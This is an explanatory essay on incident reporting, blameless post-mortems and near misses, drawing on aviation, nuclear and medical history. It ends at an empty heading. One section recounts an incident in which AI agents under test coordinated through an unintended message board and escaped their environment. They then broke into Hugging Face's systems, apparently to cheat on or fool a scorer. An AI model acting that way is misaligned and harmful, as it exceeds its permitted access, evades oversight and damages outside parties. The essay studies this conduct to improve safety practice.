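# Learning from Failure in AI Safety Research: Incident Reporting, Blameless Post-Mortems and Near Misses

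## What learning from failure means, and where the practices come from

Learning from failure means noticing that something went wrong, or nearly did, reporting it, finding out why, changing something to prevent a repeat, and warning others who face the same risk. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and the engineers who keep large websites running all have procedures for it. AI safety research, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is newer to it.

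### TWA Flight 514

The modern US system for reporting aviation hazards grew out of one crash. On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to Dulles because of high crosswinds. The plane was in cloud and still 44 nautical miles from Dulles when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain saw 1,800 feet on the approach chart and took it as the altitude to descend to, and the first officer started down at once. But 1,800 feet was safe only much closer to the airport. The plane hit the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people aboard died.

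The accident described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) is hard to put down to simple carelessness. During the descent, the captain noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart, discussed it with his crew, and decided that it did not apply. He believed that a controller with radar would not clear him for the approach until he was past the high ground, while the controller believed that the crew was doing its own navigation and would keep clear of the hills. The side view on the chart, which the crew seems to have relied on, left out the higher minimums further from the airport. The board still named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, and traced that decision to unclear air traffic procedures.

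About six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, landed safely, and discovered it when they reviewed the chart on the ground. The NTSB did not name their airline, but a later NASA paper, *ASRS*, identified it as United. The crew reported the mistake through a programme the airline had started that January, which let pilots report safety problems without giving their names and without fear of punishment.

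After receiving the report, the airline had a representative speak to the control tower at Dulles. The representative understood that controllers would now give this clearance at about 30 nautical miles and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. The airline also went over the approach with several of its pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. It sent its crews a notice about checking minimum altitudes. Apart from the conversation with the tower, the warning stayed inside the company. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to the pilots of other airlines.

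The episode separates into five steps, and some of them went much better than others.

1. **Notice.** The first crew reviewed an approach that had ended in a normal landing. Many people would have gone home.
2. **Report.** They had somewhere to take it. Most pilots did not: the FAA had no formal channel for this kind of hazard, and witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment.
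3. **Investigate.** The airline asked whether its pilots could read the chart. That was a weak test, since pilots who know that a chart has caused trouble will read it with more care than a crew in the middle of a descent.
4. **Fix.** The remedy was a reminder to crews and an informal understanding with one tower. Six weeks later a controller at Dulles cleared Flight 514 from 44 miles out.
5. **Tell others.** Nobody told TWA's pilots.

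Even earlier, the US Air Force and TWA itself had warned the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The board listed the agency's slowness, over several years, to act on the confusion as a contributing factor (one of several conditions that together made the accident possible or more likely).

Remedies came quickly after the crash. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the agency ordered ground-proximity warning equipment for all airliners by December 1975, told controllers to include altitude restrictions in clearances of this kind, and set up an incident reporting system. Some of this work was under way before the investigators had finished, as Linda Werfelman noted fifty years later in the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. The FAA could have made the rule on altitude restrictions in October, because it needed no new technology.

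### The basic terms

An ordinary mistake at an AI laboratory can illustrate the main terms. Suppose a team wants to test a model as an agent, letting it take actions on a computer instead of only writing answers. The test should run on a sealed network, but an engineer copies settings from an old project that leave the internet connection on.

If the test goes ahead and the model changes files on a stranger's server, the laboratory has had an *incident*, an event in which a system or a person's work caused harm or broke a safety boundary. If a colleague happens to spot the setting a minute before the start, the laboratory has had a *near miss*, an event that could have become an incident but did not, through luck or a last safeguard. If another engineer had copied the same file two months before the incident, found the problem, corrected it for her own test and told no one, her discovery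 would be a *precursor*, an earlier event that shares part of the causal chain of a later accident. The October flight into Dulles was a near miss that became a precursor on December 1. People can recognise a near miss when it happens, but they can identify a precursor for certain only afterwards, which is a good reason to write near misses down.

Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) includes any undesired or unexpected behaviour that "causes or could cause harm", so near misses count as incidents. A narrower definition that separates near misses from incidents is more useful for finding out how often only luck prevented harm.

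A *post-mortem* is a written review, after an incident or a near miss, of what happened, why, and what will change. At the laboratory, it might be four pages on the copied settings. In a *blameless* post-mortem, reviewers look for the conditions of work that led to the error rather than a culprit. They would investigate why the template had the connection on by default and why nothing checked the setting before the run. They would care little about which engineer copied the file, because the next engineer would probably have copied it too.

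Under a *just culture* policy, managers do not punish honest mistakes, but they do punish recklessness and concealment. The engineer who copied the file and admitted it would not be punished, but a colleague who knew that the connection was on, ran the test anyway to meet a deadline and then deleted the logs would be. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the FAA's thinking here owes much to the psychologist James Reason, who in 1997 divided safety culture into four connected parts: a reporting culture, a just culture, a flexible culture and a learning culture. For example, staff who expect punishment will not report incidents, and they have little reason to report them if the organisation never changes its procedures.

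### Where the practices come from

Aviation investigated the causes of accidents before it had a way of collecting warnings. In an essay that Longreads excerpted, the aviation writer Kyra Dempsey traces the blameless approach to the middle of the twentieth century. In 1951, experts from many countries drew up common rules for accident investigation as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. When two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, American investigators faulted neither crew, since the pilots probably could not have seen each other in time. They attributed the accident to the lack of any reliable way to prevent such collisions. Dempsey openly speculates that the norm arose because early crashes left few witnesses, pilots had high social standing, and everyone assumed that flying was dangerous.

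But that kind of investigation starts only after a crash. In the 1970s, aviation also began collecting reports from people who had survived their mistakes, first through programmes at single airlines and then, from April 1976, through the national Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because pilots would not have trusted the agency that could take away their licences.

The turning point for nuclear power was the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators, confused by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling that would have kept the event minor, and the reactor suffered severe damage. The presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, published its findings in *The Need For Change* (1979). Operators at the Davis-Besse plant had made the same error in September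 1977, without serious consequences. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor systems at both plants, saw the danger. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent none.

The Kemeny Commission found that the kind of valve that stuck open in the Three Mile Island accident had done so nine times before at plants with the same manufacturer's reactors, and that the manufacturer had not told its customers. One of Three Mile Island's own valves had stuck a year before the accident. In response, the plant installed an indicator light, but it showed only that the control room had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. On the day of the accident, the light added to the confusion.

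The nuclear industry's problem was different from the airlines' because engineers had already noticed the hazard, written it down and partly analysed it. The Kemeny Commission said that the system lacked "closure", meaning that people raised important safety issues and studied them to some depth but did not resolve them or get the lessons to those who most needed them. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, the summaries could take months to circulate, and the training department gave one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. The commission asked for a systematic, industry-wide exchange of operating experience. The industry had by then created a peer body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* counts among the main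 responses to the accident.

Both stories warrant some caution, because an investigator who knows how an accident happened can nearly always find someone who saw it coming, and neither inquiry counted the equally urgent memos about things that never went wrong. The commission's view that the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident is plausible but untestable. It is easier to defend the narrower finding that nobody was responsible for deciding what to do about the warning and making sure it was done.

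Medical errors kill people one at a time, so medicine had no single crash to investigate. The field changed because of a report, the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), first released in November 1999. *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Even the lower figure exceeded the 43,458 deaths from motor vehicle accidents. Both estimates were extrapolated to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997, the lower one from a study in Colorado and Utah and the higher one from a study in New York. The wide range suggests that hospitals were poor at counting their own failures.

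The Institute of Medicine's book opens with the deaths of Betsy Lehman, a *Boston Globe* health reporter who was given an overdose during chemotherapy, and Ben Kolb, an eight-year-old who died after a drug mix-up in minor surgery. Its central argument was that good people were working in bad systems, and that a legitimate fear of lawsuits kept them from reporting errors. Some of this thinking came directly from aviation. Charles Billings, a founder of NASA's reporting system, had presented its lessons at a patient safety conference in November 1998. NASA's system is voluntary, but the institute's plan included mandatory reporting, along with a national patient safety centre, according to the National Academies' announcement, *Preventing Death and Injury From Medical Errors Requires Dramatic, System-Wide Changes* (1999).

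The software industry adopted these practices last. In the 2010s, engineers at companies such as Etsy and Google began to write publicly about blameless post-mortems for outages, when a website or service stops working. Outages are common and usually leave detailed logs, so teams can practice reviewing them often. AI laboratories adopted the practice too, but at first only for outages. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues surveyed incident reporting for AI before the European Union's AI Act came into force. They found that OpenAI reported product outages, but they knew of no policy at any major AI laboratory for reporting safety incidents.

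### Two ways of avoiding failure

AI safety researchers work in four kinds of organization. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and employ many of the people who study their risks. Outside evaluators such as METR test those models, often with access the companies give them. Governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The fourth kind is university groups, which often work on smaller models that anyone can download.

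Any of these can keep its record clean without doing better work, either by concealing a failure or by skipping a test or experiment that might fail.

Competition, liability and reputation give companies reasons to conceal failures. Brundage and colleagues observed that AI developers have an incentive to report mainly good news, because the organisation that discloses an incident bears the embarrassment alone while everyone else shares the benefit. NASA's *ASRS* describes the same temptation in airlines, where worries about liability distort internal investigations and a company may suppress safety information that would embarrass it or put it at a competitive disadvantage. Ignorance of the value of reporting does not seem to be the obstacle. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, which Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, 49 of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should report accidents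 and near misses to the appropriate state bodies and to one another. But the first laboratory to file a report might suffer considerable harm, a risk that experts do not take by answering a survey.

Academics have less to fear from lawsuits than from their own field. A researcher who finds a bug in her published code can issue a correction and perhaps lose the result that got her hired, or say nothing and hope nobody reruns the code. Outside evaluators also have to worry that a company might not invite them back if it dislikes what they publish.

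Skipping a test is harder to catch than hiding its result, because there is no result to find. A company has a reason not to test its model for a dangerous ability, since if it finds one it may have to delay a release and explain the finding to regulators, and perhaps one day to a court. In universities, the pressure comes from publication. Journals and conferences prefer positive results, so a doctoral student with three years of funding has good reason to choose an experiment that will probably work over one that would settle whether a popular safety method fails.

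None of this has to be intentional. The Kemeny Commission found that before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear engineers had studied the rupture of a huge cooling pipe in great detail and assumed that if they could handle that, they didn't need to worry much about smaller leaks like the one that started the accident.

The same measures also affect the two habits differently. Protecting people who report failures helps with concealment, since somebody already knows about the failure and might be willing to talk, but it does little when nobody ran the test. A rule that penalises laboratories for the failures they find, without also requiring them to look, gives them another reason not to look.

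## Recognising a near miss before it becomes an accident

An organisation that looks for its failures will mostly find small ones. These are useful because serious accidents are too rare to learn from quickly, and each one harms somebody. Near misses happen more often, and counting them gives an early estimate of how many accidents to expect.

### A simple calculation

The expected number of accidents is the number of precursors multiplied by the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. (Engineers who use this formula apply "precursor" to any event that could have led to an accident, before they know whether one will follow.)

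Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tests of AI agents in a year. In 40 of them, an agent gets past every barrier except the last, a firewall between the test network and the internet. If the firewall fails 1 time in 50, the laboratory should expect:

40 × 1/50 = 0.8 accidents a year

That figure is an average over many such years. In any single year, the chance of no accident is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%, so the laboratory could easily finish the year with a clean record and conclude that its tests are safe. If it then corrected some settings and near misses fell from 40 a year to 10, staff would see the improvement within a year. Accidents would fall from an average of 0.8 a year to 0.2, and that change might take a decade or more to notice.

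The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a more careful version of this method since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take each event at a reactor, identify what had already failed, and estimate the chance of core damage given those failures, rather than applying one failure rate to every event. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

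The laboratory's estimate of 0.8 depends on several assumptions. One is that staff noticed every near miss. If they caught only half, the true figure is 1.6. Another is that the laboratory knows how often its firewall fails, which a good record doesn't establish. A firewall that has stopped 40 agents out of 40 could still have a failure rate as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean almost three accidents a year. To measure the rate more precisely, the laboratory would have to attack its own firewall many times.

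The formula also fails if the same cause produces the near miss and weakens the safeguard. For example, an engineer who copies a bad settings file may disable the inner barriers and the firewall together. Finally, the formula assumes that last year's rates will hold next year, which is doubtful when each new model is better at getting past barriers than the one before.

Some safety managers have assumed a fixed ratio between minor events and serious ones instead of estimating how often safeguards fail, which is hard. The best-known ratio comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He wrote that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. In 1969, Frank Bird studied a much larger set of industrial accidents and found 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage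 and 10 minor injuries for every serious injury. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check how he got his figures.

A bigger problem is that the ratio depends on the hazard. People often trip on stairs and rarely die, but a refinery explosion usually causes serious harm. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A review panel led by James Baker found in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions and fires. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if it took a fall in the number of rude chatbot answers as evidence that its agents would stay inside their test environments.

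### Why people take near misses for successes

Even a complete list of near misses is of little use if its readers think everything went well. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in a series of experiments, published in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) describes an earlier experiment in which participants, including NASA staff and contractors as well as students, judged a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, he had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem and the spacecraft survived only because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager's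 decisions and leadership about as highly when the spacecraft survived by luck as when the mission succeeded, and lower when it was lost.

Another experiment put participants in charge of a rover on Mars as a dust storm approached. They could stop to protect the wheels and lose time, or drive on and risk wrecking the vehicle. All of them knew the probability of damage. Some also learned that earlier rovers had driven through such storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with roughly one in eight of the others.

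It can be reasonable to lower one's estimate of a risk after surviving it several times. But these participants already knew the probability, and Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made the same odds feel less dangerous.

A near miss can also make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared two ways of describing a narrow escape, using hurricanes and offshore drilling among its examples. People took fewer precautions after an event they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The wording of an incident log may therefore matter a good deal, since the same event can be recorded as "the firewall blocked the connection" or "one firewall rule was all that kept the agent off the internet".

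Experiments with imaginary rovers may not tell us much about experienced professionals. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used US data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether each airline's accident rate fell after different kinds of experience. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger. Accidents were rare in this period and near misses were not randomly assigned to airlines, so the study can't prove what caused the improvements, but the pattern matches what the experiments would predict.

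When near misses repeat without causing harm, people can come to accept risks they would once have rejected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had first found damage to a seal in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the problem, concluded that there was a margin of safety, and accepted the damage. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers widened the range they considered acceptable.

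Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept something that violates their own standards because nothing bad has happened as a result. She argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, holding the required reviews and filing the required papers. Her explanation fits the final months less well. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that people could die if the seals failed. On the night before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying in such cold weather, and the company's managers overruled them.

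That night's discussion also contained a statistical mistake. The engineers compared only the flights with seal damage, and found some in warm weather and some in cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage, and reported in 1986 that seals had suffered damage on all four flights launched below 65°F but on only 3 of the 20 launched in warmer weather. An AI laboratory that logs its near misses should therefore log the basic conditions of its uneventful runs too.

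### How the Davis-Besse warning got stuck

Several people recognised the danger in a September 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, even though the outcome didn't make it obvious. A valve stuck, as the same kind of valve would at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, and the operators made the same error because a rising water level on their instruments misled them. According to the Kemeny Commission, Davis-Besse happened to be running at only 9% of full power, and its operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Three Mile Island was at nearly full power, and the leak lasted more than two hours.

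In February 1978, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for new instructions to operators, writing that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have damaged the fuel if it had happened at full power. No one at the company showed that he was wrong. Colleagues who dealt with the power plants worried that his instructions might overfill the cooling system, and in August they asked another part of the company to settle the point. They still had no clear answer in March 1979. Their question was reasonable, but it had no deadline, and no one had to either send the instructions or explain why not.

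The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also investigated Davis-Besse but did not tell other plants what their operators should do. One of its own inspectors, James Creswell, kept raising concerns about the plant. He eventually went over his superiors' heads and met two of the commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the most they could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

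Staff had seen warning signs for weeks. The main source on what they saw is the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a shared internal service as a message board where agents left notes for one another, which the company had not intended. The team also noticed that agents had reached the internet when they should not have.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

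Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the service knocked it offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down that day and cancelled the agents' credentials, and on July 6 OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw. Responders also deployed a rebuilt version with new restrictions. On July 7, OpenAI let its cybersecurity tests resume. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

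When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown AI system had attacked it, OpenAI did not yet know of its own connection to the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. While investigating on July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials that matched ones Hugging Face already knew were stolen. They told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. On July 25, more than eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

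#### Who knew, and what they decided

It is only partly clear how far the warnings spread inside OpenAI. OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. Evidently, neither what the May team saw nor what the responders found in June had reached those leaders in a usable form. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether the May team told anyone, or why it did or did not.

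The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that on several occasions, including the one in May, a team saw the message board and decided neither to halt work nor to report it upwards. That goes further than OpenAI's wording. There is a recorded decision not to stop the run for June, but only a recorded observation for May. The team in May may have deliberately chosen not to act, a message may have gone astray, or the team may have been busy and never really considered the question. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others, which seems fair.

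Agents had already broken a safety boundary in May, which under the definitions used here was an incident rather than a near miss, and it became a precursor of the larger incident in July. But no outsider had complained of harm, and the signs were easy to dismiss because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. Someone on call who traces an alert to such a test may well feel that they have explained it.

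The response on July 5 was quick and, as a repair to a compromised service, fairly thorough. But like the airline after the first Dulles approach, people dealt with the specific fault and missed the general problem. The agents had spent weeks looking for ways out and helping one another find them. Closing the routes they had used was unlikely to be enough, but the tests restarted after two days.

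Weekends may have played a part. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and July 5 was on a holiday weekend. Hugging Face also had trouble on a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a fix to its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened.

It is easy to judge the people involved too harshly. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed that summer, and without that number nobody can say how unusual the June alert looked. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to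 look for.

#### Where the accounts differ

The evaluator METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

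OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) also describes them as seeking answers stored on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both explanations, tasks that nobody could solve as intended play a large role. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30% to 40%. The motive matters because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool a scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would help in either case.

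Hugging Face's first statement described an attacker of unknown origin, and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. By the time it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27, it knew whose agents they were. Its timeline starts on July 9, two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in, because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reports recovering about 17,600 separate actions. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution.

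The accounts of May are harder to reconcile. OpenAI acknowledges that on May 26 agents used Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally made public to create material on the site. It says that this happened in unrelated work and that it has no evidence of a link to the July attack. In September, researchers who had reviewed the activity gave a more serious account, reported in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). They said the agents had hijacked users' accounts and searched the site itself for vulnerabilities. Even if OpenAI is right that the two episodes were separate, the May activity was a warning worth passing on, because agents trying to complete a task had used the same company's site without permission seven weeks before the attack.

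Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question, because their investigation concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired it. The public still depends largely on OpenAI's word for what staff knew and decided in May and June.

### Deciding in advance what to escalate

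In each case, somebody saw the problem. The seal engineers and the on-call staff then had to judge how serious it was while work was under way and no harm had yet been done. The experiments suggest that people judge worst in those conditions. An organisation can make part of that judgement beforehand by writing down which events people must report, how serious each one is, and who must be told.

The US government guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, covers the training and testing of what it calls super intelligence, or SI. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become such an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable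 or imminent risk of doing so". This definition is helpful because staff can apply it on the day, without waiting to see how things turn out. By the first definition, the May and June events at OpenAI look like control incidents, even before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

The agencies ask developers to set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses, and to run drills. The guidance is voluntary, and it lists severity scores among the areas that need more work, so for now each laboratory has to design its own scale. A simple one might look like this:

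| Level | What staff see | Whom they tell | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries to cross a boundary and a safeguard stops it | The head of the evaluation, the same day | It continues, and staff log the event |
| 2 | An agent crosses a boundary inside the company, or agents communicate through a channel that nobody gave them | The head of incident response, within an hour | It stops until that person approves a restart |
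| 3 | An agent reaches the internet or another organisation's systems without permission | The head of incident response and a senior executive, at once | All tests of that kind stop |

The June alert at OpenAI would have been at level 2 and the May sighting at level 3, so a senior executive would have heard about the agents more than six weeks before the break-in. It is easy to design a scale that catches a known incident, so drills with unfamiliar cases are a better test.

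The third column should name a person and a deputy for nights and weekends. "Inform security" is too vague, because the people who understand the agents' behaviour and the people who can shut down a network often work in different teams, and each team can assume that the other is handling it.

The last column matters most because it covers what to do when nobody is sure. In June, OpenAI's test carried on because no one had found a reason to stop it. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who may stop a test and who may restart it.

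If a level 2 alert pauses work twenty times a week and nineteen of those alerts turn out to be nothing, people will begin to approve restarts without checking, or argue for a higher threshold. A higher threshold may be right, but the laboratory should document the change in writing, with the number of past alerts and their outcomes, and the decision should belong to someone whose own experiment isn't on hold.

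## How confidential reporting systems work

Confidential reporting is designed for people who have a reason to hide an event, because the mistake was their own or because describing it means criticising their manager's project. Some of the most useful warnings come from these people. An escalation scale works for events that staff have no reason to hide. In a confidential system, the receiver knows who filed a report but removes their identity before anyone else sees it. The best-known example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

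### The path of one report

In 2023, someone reported to the ASRS that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed opposite directions for the holding pattern at a navigation beacon called Gipper. A holding pattern is the oval that planes fly while they wait. A crew that followed its chart correctly could have turned the opposite way from what the controller expected. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives only the outcome of this case, but NASA handles all reports in much the same way.

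Anyone may file a report. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, 53% came from airline and air taxi pilots, and most of the rest came from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. The reporter describes the event in her own words, online or on paper, and puts her name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form.

The form goes to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence. The FAA started the programme in the spring of 1975 but soon concluded that it would learn more if another agency received the reports, and it signed an agreement with NASA that August. The FAA still funds the system but has promised not to ask for the reports, and NASA has promised not to hand them over. The analysts are mostly pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

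Two analysts read each report within five working days, decide how urgent it is, and group it with any other reports of the same event. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the reporter. People who write up their own mistakes often leave out details an expert would ask about first, such as which edition of the chart they had open.

NASA then deletes everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the account. It stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to the reporter as a receipt, and keeps no copy, so no one can call the reporter with further questions after that. Later it destroys the original report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

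In response to the Gipper report, NASA sent a notice, the less urgent of its two kinds of written alert. An FAA office confirmed that the charts disagreed, told the air traffic centre in Chicago, and expected to have them corrected by October 5. NASA could not have ordered the correction, because it can only pass a warning to whoever has the authority to act.

Few reports lead to an alert. NASA issued 36 in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received. It analyses some of the others in detail and publishes them, with identities removed, in the *ASRS Database Online*. It keeps only a broad classification of the rest. It does not check the published accounts against radar or other records. Because people choose whether to report, the database can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

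NASA's system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026, it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts.

### What the reporter gets in return

A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using a confidential report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

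The other promise covers violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, for example from a controller who saw a plane leave its assigned altitude. The FAA may still investigate and put a violation on the pilot's record, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
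- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is her proof that she filed the report. Since a finding of violation goes on her record even when the penalty is waived, she can use the waiver only about once every five years. The waiver is FAA policy rather than a statute, so a later administrator could change it without Congress.

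Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection at all. NASA forwards them with the name attached, accidents to the FAA and the NTSB, and crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. This keeps the system away from cases where the public has the strongest claim to know who did what. (Where to draw the line between an honest error and a reckless one is a harder matter, which the FAA mostly settles here with the word "inadvertent".)

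These terms give pilots a selfish reason to report, which probably explains some of the reports. A pilot who has drifted off her altitude will file one even if she doesn't care about helping other pilots. The reports are still useful, but the system may receive fewer about hazards that couldn't get anyone into trouble.

Unlike pilots, AI researchers have no licence that an agency could offer to spare. They mainly risk being dismissed or taken off a project by their employer, and perhaps being sued for revealing company secrets. An equivalent of the FAA's waiver would therefore have to come from the laboratory itself or from a law that binds it.

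### Confidential or anonymous?

In an anonymous system, even the receiver doesn't know who sent the report. This suits someone who trusts nobody in the organisation or thinks a court might order the receiver to hand over its files. But the receiver can't check details with the reporter or give her a receipt that protects her later. It also can't tell whether five reports came from five people or from one person with a grudge. Some software solves part of the problem by letting an anonymous reporter return with a code and answer questions, but this only works if she comes back.

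Confidential reporting lets the receiver phone the person who filed a report and send them a receipt, but that person has to trust the receiver. While the receiver holds the name, a careless email or a court order could expose it. NASA limits that risk by holding names only briefly.

Removing a name may not be enough to conceal who wrote a report. Thousands of crews fly similar approaches every day, but a laboratory may have only one team of six that tests agents on a particular kind of task. If a report mentions the task and the date, everyone on the team will know who wrote it. A receiver in a small field has to remove such details or make them vague, and may have to hold some reports until it can publish several similar ones together. This makes the published version less useful to engineers, who often need those details.

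Whether confidential or anonymous reporting is better depends on who is reporting. Wei and Heim (2026) suggest in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that anonymity is most useful for people who fear reprisals and for outsiders who were not involved in the event. A laboratory could reasonably run a confidential channel and also accept anonymous reports, though it can do less with them.

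### Where reporting fails

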